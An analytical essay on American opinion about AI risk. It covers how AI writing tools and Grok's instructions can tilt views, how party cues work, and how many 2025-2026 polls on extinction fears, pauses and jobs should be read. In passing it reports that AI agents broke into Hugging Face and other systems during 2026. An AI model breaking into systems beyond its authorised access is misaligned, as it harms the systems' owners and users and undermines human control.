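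Suppose people rate the danger from AI on a scale from 0 to 100 and start with an average of 40. A writing tool moves every post a tenth of the way towards 60, so *m* is 0.9 and the first edit adds an average of 2 points. If *λ* is 0.3, the average view rises to 41.4 after one round. In the next round, people start from those slightly higher views, and the tool raises them again, so the average reaches 42.3 and eventually settles at 43.8. The final shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are:

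| Stubbornness (*λ*) | Shift from a single edit | Final shift in the average view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 points | 1.3 points |
| 0.3 | 2 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.1 | 2 points | 9.5 points |

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with 60% using an AI editor for posts about abortion. In the most extreme case, the average opinion shifted 8.9 times as much as it would from a single round of editing. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the tool favoured the smaller side.

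In the model, people who adopt the tool always use it and publish what it gives them. Readers take an edited post at face value and average it into their own view, however far apart the two are. In practice, some people would recognise polished AI prose and discount it, or ignore claims too distant from their own views, as in the bounded-confidence models. The model also leaves out news and events, and a real incident might move opinion more than years of slightly altered posts.

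The topics did not include AI risk, so it is unclear which way these tools push warnings about AI. In the simplest version of the model, the tool pulls every view towards the same point. If that point were moderate, the tool would soften both stark warnings and dismissive posts. But real edits can also make a mild post more emphatic. An advocate could test the direction by asking several models to improve the same warnings, then having readers rate the originals and the edited versions without knowing which were edited.

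Platforms can change which views their AI features favour. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X in which Grok, an AI model, explains other people's posts. Grok's explanations supported posts against abortion more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. Most of this difference came from an instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives". When the researchers removed it, the difference was no longer statistically significant. For posts about AI risk, the same instruction might favour either warnings or reassurance, depending on which Grok treats as the mainstream view.

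## Party division and the polls of 2025 and 2026

How people respond to a warning can depend on who else believes it, and in the United States that often means which party. Democrats worry far more than Republicans about climate change, for example, so a stranger may stop listening to an advocate who raises it before hearing any evidence. If AI risk becomes as partisan, the choice between a stark warning and a measured one could matter less than which politician delivers it.

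An issue polarises when the supporters of different parties move towards opposite positions on it. Suppose half of Democrats and half of Republicans want a pause in AI development. If the figures a year later are 70% and 30%, the issue has polarised, even though support across the country is about the same. If they are 70% and 55%, a gap has opened but support has risen in both parties, which is much better for anyone who wants a pause.

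Voters from different parties can agree about AI and still dislike each other. In the experiment on X's feed by Gauthier and colleagues, opinions on some current issues shifted, but dislike of the other party did not.

### What a party label does to an opinion

A party cue is information about which party or leader supports a position. *Party over Policy* (2003), by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, showed how strong such cues can be. Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a news report about a proposed welfare programme that paid a family with one child either about $800 a month or $250. When the report did not mention the parties, liberals preferred the higher payment and conservatives the lower one. When it did, liberals supported whichever programme the Democrats backed and conservatives whichever one the Republicans backed, and the amount hardly mattered. The students believed they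 had judged the programme on its details.

However, the political scientist John Bullock found in 2011 that people given plenty of detail about a policy relied on it at least as much as on party cues.

In a newer test, Flores and colleagues (2022) asked nearly 13,000 people in seven countries to judge plans for managing the Covid-19 pandemic, and varied who was behind each plan. People preferred plans from their own side's politicians, but plans from a coalition of both sides, or from scientific experts, won more support and divided people less.

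No experiment seems to have done the same for AI policy, for example by telling some Republicans that Donald Trump opposes a pause, others that Steve Bannon supports one, and a third group neither. The evidence on party and AI therefore comes from polls, which show what each party's voters think but not how they formed those views.

### Fear of extinction in both parties

The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon's warning. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by respondents' vote in the 2024 presidential election.

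| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk that it will | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk that it will | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |
| No opinion on a pause | 22% | 16% | 13% |

In all, 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) puts the totals at 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters, slightly less than the separate answers add up to, probably because of rounding. Another 15% of adults saw a very small risk and 7% none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*

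The bleakest answer was equally common in both groups of voters. The groups differed almost entirely in how many people saw a "significant" risk. If each group had about 700 people in the sample, chance could produce a gap of about five points, so the ten-point gap is probably real.

The gap on a pause was 14 points, but the samples were too small to be confident that the true gap is more than ten. The balance of opinion within each group is more informative. Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points and Trump voters by only four. Most Trump voters see a serious danger, but they are almost evenly split on whether to pause. Johanna Roniger saw a similar mismatch among the Republicans in her experiment.

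Most people with no opinion on a pause voted for neither Trump nor Harris. If Trump and Harris voters each made up 30% of the sample, about a third of everyone else must have had no opinion. Many of those people did not vote in 2024, and a party cue may mean little to someone who doesn't support a party. An advocate would find more undecided people in this group than among either party's loyal voters.

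### A wider gap on the environment

An Associated Press (AP) poll published the same week found the parties much further apart on AI's effect on the environment. About two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned, compared with about half of independents and four in ten Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

The gap between the parties seems to have widened. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, reported a 13-point difference in 2025, when about half of Democrats were highly concerned. If the 13 points refer to the share who were highly concerned, the Republican figure was in the high thirties, close to where it is now, and the gap grew because Democrats became more worried.

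One explanation is that the word "environment" was already associated with one party before AI became a public issue. Yet about 60% of people in both parties supported limits on new data centres, which are the main way AI affects the environment. A Republican who dislikes climate campaigners can still object to a higher electricity bill. Someone who wants those limits would do well to talk about bills and water in Republican areas and avoid the word "environment".

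But part of the contrast with the extinction question may come from how the pollsters counted. The AP figure leaves out people who were only somewhat concerned, whereas the Politico figure includes everyone who saw a moderate risk. Other questions unrelated to the environment also produced wide partisan gaps. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP's pollsters in October that AI was developing too fast.

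Polls since 2023 are consistent with the parties drifting apart on AI, but each poll asked something different. The radio station WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reports a YouGov survey from August 2023 in which 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In February 2026, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) still found that the parties had largely the same views on AI. By April, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. The gaps of September and October followed. A question about favourability might have shown the same gap in 2023. On at least one repeated question, the parties came closer together. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were still the most trusting group on AI, but that their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any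 political group.

### What the leaders said

Trump has dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected a slowdown, mainly because he thinks China would gain from it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and called on Trump to agree to a pause with China's leader, Xi Jinping. Sanders compared the idea of a pause to Ronald Reagan's arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev.

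Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed with the comparison. But he would start with sanctions that cut China off from American chips, and he wants Chinese scientists out of American laboratories. On 15 September he and Sanders were the main speakers at a Washington forum called the Pro-Human Assembly. Both want to slow AI, but Bannon might see a treaty that Sanders would sign as surrender.

Only 40% of Trump's voters told Public First that development should continue, whereas most would have said so if they had simply adopted his view. That share was 12 points higher than among Harris voters, so his opinion may have had some effect. But Republicans have tended to distrust regulation since long before AI, which would produce a gap without any cue from Trump. Republicans who listened to both Trump and Bannon in September also heard opposite advice.

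Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI. In the Fox poll, voters preferred the Democrats on the issue by 51% to 46%, a gap within the margin of error. An NBC News poll in March found that voters trusted neither party on it, according to The Washington Times (2026). In AP's October poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage. Voters have not had as clear a signal about AI as the students in Cohen's experiment, who read that one party backed a bill and the other opposed it. The small partisan gap on extinction is therefore weak evidence that the issue will not become polarised. Trump's allies were already trying to label the issue when they set out to make Dario Amodei the face of "doomerism".

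Details of AI policy may be easier to polarise than regulation in general. In a poll that ended on 2 April, 75% of Americans wanted more AI regulation and only 11% were not sure, but 30% of the same people were not sure about the federal government blocking state AI laws (YouGov, 2026). People who have never thought about which level of government should write the rules have little basis for an opinion except who supports each side.

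### Six questions about the end of humanity

Pollsters have asked about extinction in many ways. MarketingProfs reports a YouGov poll from late 2024, and Android Central reports one that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025. YouGov asked in 2026 about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Politico's poll and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed in September.

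| When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 36% |
| October 2025 | Likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| 2026 | Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Mid-September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
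| Late September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The differences between these figures don't necessarily reflect changes in public opinion. Taken at face value, they would mean that fear of extinction halved between October 2025 and June 2026, then more than doubled by September and rose another ten points in two weeks.

Take a librarian who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 15%, which Rethink Priorities found to be about the median answer when it asked Americans for a number. She could reasonably call this a "moderate" risk, so she counts towards the 63%. She is somewhat concerned that AI "could" threaten human survival, so she counts towards the 73%. But she doesn't think extinction is likely, so she is missing from the 27%. Her opinion is the same in all three polls. (The single most common answer to Rethink Priorities was about 1%, so even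 "the typical American's estimate" depends on the choice of average.)

People also agree with statements fairly easily. In the October 2025 poll, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity and 60% said it was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, so at least 13% must have said both. These answers can be consistent, since AI could help solve such problems before destroying humanity, but some respondents were probably just agreeing with whatever statement they saw.

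A poll's answer options can matter as much as its question. In mid-March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. About two weeks later, only 28% told YouGov that its effects on their own lives would be negative. Quinnipiac asked people to pick between harm and good, while YouGov also offered "neither positive nor negative", which another 28% chose.

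The same problem affects polls on what to do. Politico's 48% for a pause came from a choice between pausing and continuing. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. So a good part of the support for a pause probably comes from people who would prefer a milder measure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development.

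The Quinnipiac figures may understate how many people would accept a stop, because people chose only one of the four options on pace. The Politico result suggests that many who picked "slow down" might accept a stop if that were the only proposal before Congress. This limits how well the figures support moderate demands, although an advocate could still point out that nearly three times as many people accept standards as want a stop.

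### Questions that pollsters repeated

To measure a change in opinion, pollsters have to ask similar samples the same question in the same way. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, but some exist, mostly on everyday harms. Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, reports how two answers in Quinnipiac's polls changed in the year to March 2026, and TechSpot reports the change in a third. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* gives results from two times Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question.

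| Pollster | Repeated question | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026; 53%, September 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| Quinnipiac | Concerned AI will make own job obsolete (employed people) | 21%, 2025 | 30%, March 2026 |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 73%, 2025 | 79%, 2026 |
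| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

Americans' views of AI clearly became more negative between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026. The rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series is less certain, because chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points if the August sample was about as large as September's 1,277.

YouGov has repeatedly asked whether people are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned. By late 2024, the figure was 36%. The 2023 question followed another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have raised the percentage. But a second poll with changed wording got about the same result, so the fall was probably real. YouGov found that concern rose again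 after March 2025, more than a year before the summer of break-ins.

The ten-point fall suggests that the worry of September 2026 may not last. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and the signatories of two famous statements warned the public about AI, and within two years a good part of the concern had gone. Perhaps people stopped believing warnings that hadn't come true, as Kevin Roose suspected. They may also have got used to ChatGPT.

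### Warnings, break-ins, jobs and data centres

The 11-point rise on Quinnipiac's harm question came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and before Coxon resigned in September, so neither event can have caused it. After both events, the figure was 53%, about the same as in March. Either the two biggest AI stories of the year did not affect this opinion, or something else offset their effect.

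However, the question is about daily life, and someone can come to fear superintelligence without expecting harm from the AI tools they use every day. YouGov reported in late September that concerns about AI were rising quickly, so the warnings may have affected beliefs about catastrophe without changing the broader judgement. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. About half of the people in Politico's poll thought AI leaders who warned of extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

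Worry about jobs is a more plausible explanation for the rise up to March. It grew over the same period, and in Gallup's polls it grew most among people at particular stages of their careers. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%. But worries about jobs and extinction do not always rise together. In 2025, YouGov found that more people feared the end of the human race, while fewer people than in March expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry.

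In March, 65% of Americans opposed building a data centre for AI in their community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Lichtenberg thought this grievance had prepared the public for Coxon. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the grievance and fear of extinction as separate sources of opposition to the industry. A pollster could test these views by checking whether people who live near a proposed data centre are more afraid of extinction than other people are. If they are not, the grievance has probably not affected their beliefs about catastrophe.

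Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that AI use had increased while opinion of AI had worsened. By February, 63% of Americans had used AI, though YouGov (2026) found that only 23% used it regularly. In YouGov's April poll, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, but only 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Given this gap, personal experience is very unlikely to be the main source of people's negative opinions. News, conversation and politics seem more likely sources.

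Adults under 30 were also more concerned than those over 60 in AP's October poll, although younger adults are more likely to have used AI. So using AI does not seem to reassure people much. But young adults are also more likely to be looking for their first jobs, and a poll that compares age groups can't separate the effect of that from the effect of using AI.

### When everything happens at once

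Public First asked its questions just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call to slow AI development, and two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Candidates in the midterm elections were also arguing about data centres at the time. No earlier Politico poll with the same questions seems to exist, so the 63% cannot show whether opinion changed, let alone why.

A survey that questioned the same people twice could establish more. Suppose a pollster had asked them about extinction in June and again in late September, and worry had risen from 40% to 52% in counties with a planned data centre and from 40% to 48% everywhere else. If the two kinds of county would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the data centres would account for four of the 12 points. The other eight would come from causes that affected the whole country. The pollster couldn't divide those eight points between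 the break-in, the warnings and worries about jobs, because all three affected both kinds of county.

Timing could help separate them. The fear of losing a job to AI builds up over months, but Coxon resigned on a particular day. A pollster who interviewed a thousand people every day could look for a jump in the week of the resignation. Jones's automated survey runs every day, but its samples are too small to detect one.

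Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already provides a good baseline for part of this. It reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each. Largely the same people answered the same questions in February and March and again in June and July. The second survey ended on 19 July, before most people had heard about OpenAI's agents. A third survey would show which individuals changed their minds over the summer and autumn.

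Even perfect data might not show how much each cause contributed. Suppose the break-in alone would have raised worry by two points and Coxon's warning alone by one, but together they raised it by eight because the break-in made the warning believable. Five of those points would exist only because people heard about both, so they could not be divided between the two causes. The Engagious focus groups suggest that something like this could happen, since the break-in seemed to persuade people whom executives' warnings had not. An advocate who believed this would prepare a clear explanation and wait for the next incident instead of trying to make the warning more frightening.

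### Worried about extinction and voting on something else

The poll for The Argument is the best evidence on salience. In it, 27% of voters said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. Twenty-five percent of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues.

These figures imply that about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably wipe out humanity and ranked it among their top two issues, while about 4% ranked it there without expecting extinction. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction considered AI a top issue, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these rates imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether voters considered AI a top issue.

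Some of them may have agreed with a statement they had barely considered. Others may expect extinction in a few centuries, or think that neither they nor any candidate could do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by AP, was mainly worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also brought up *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. If Kim Witte's model is right, a more alarming description of the danger would not help him.

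In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the least effective of six themes at getting people to act. Some people have since acted on extinction warnings, probably including volunteers who joined PauseAI after Coxon resigned. But if 27% of voters expect extinction, they number in the tens of millions, and hardly any of them joined PauseAI. As a claim about the general public, the 2025 finding is consistent with everything pollsters measured up to early June.

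The Argument's poll came before both the break-in and Coxon's warning, so it is harder to say whether its finding still holds. Later polls are mixed. In an October AP poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Concern about loss of control may have caught up with concern about jobs, but people could rate both highly because the poll did not make them choose. Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, did make people choose between two dangers. In that poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, the more familiar danger, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

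Support for regulating AI is much more widespread than a sense of urgency about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI, and its analyst said that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". Legislators who want to pass safety standards can cite this finding, but opponents can reply that few voters will punish them for inaction, and the polls in June would have supported that argument. A pollster could test whether the September warnings changed this by repeating The Argument's two questions and then asking people whether they had called, donated or changed their vote because of AI.
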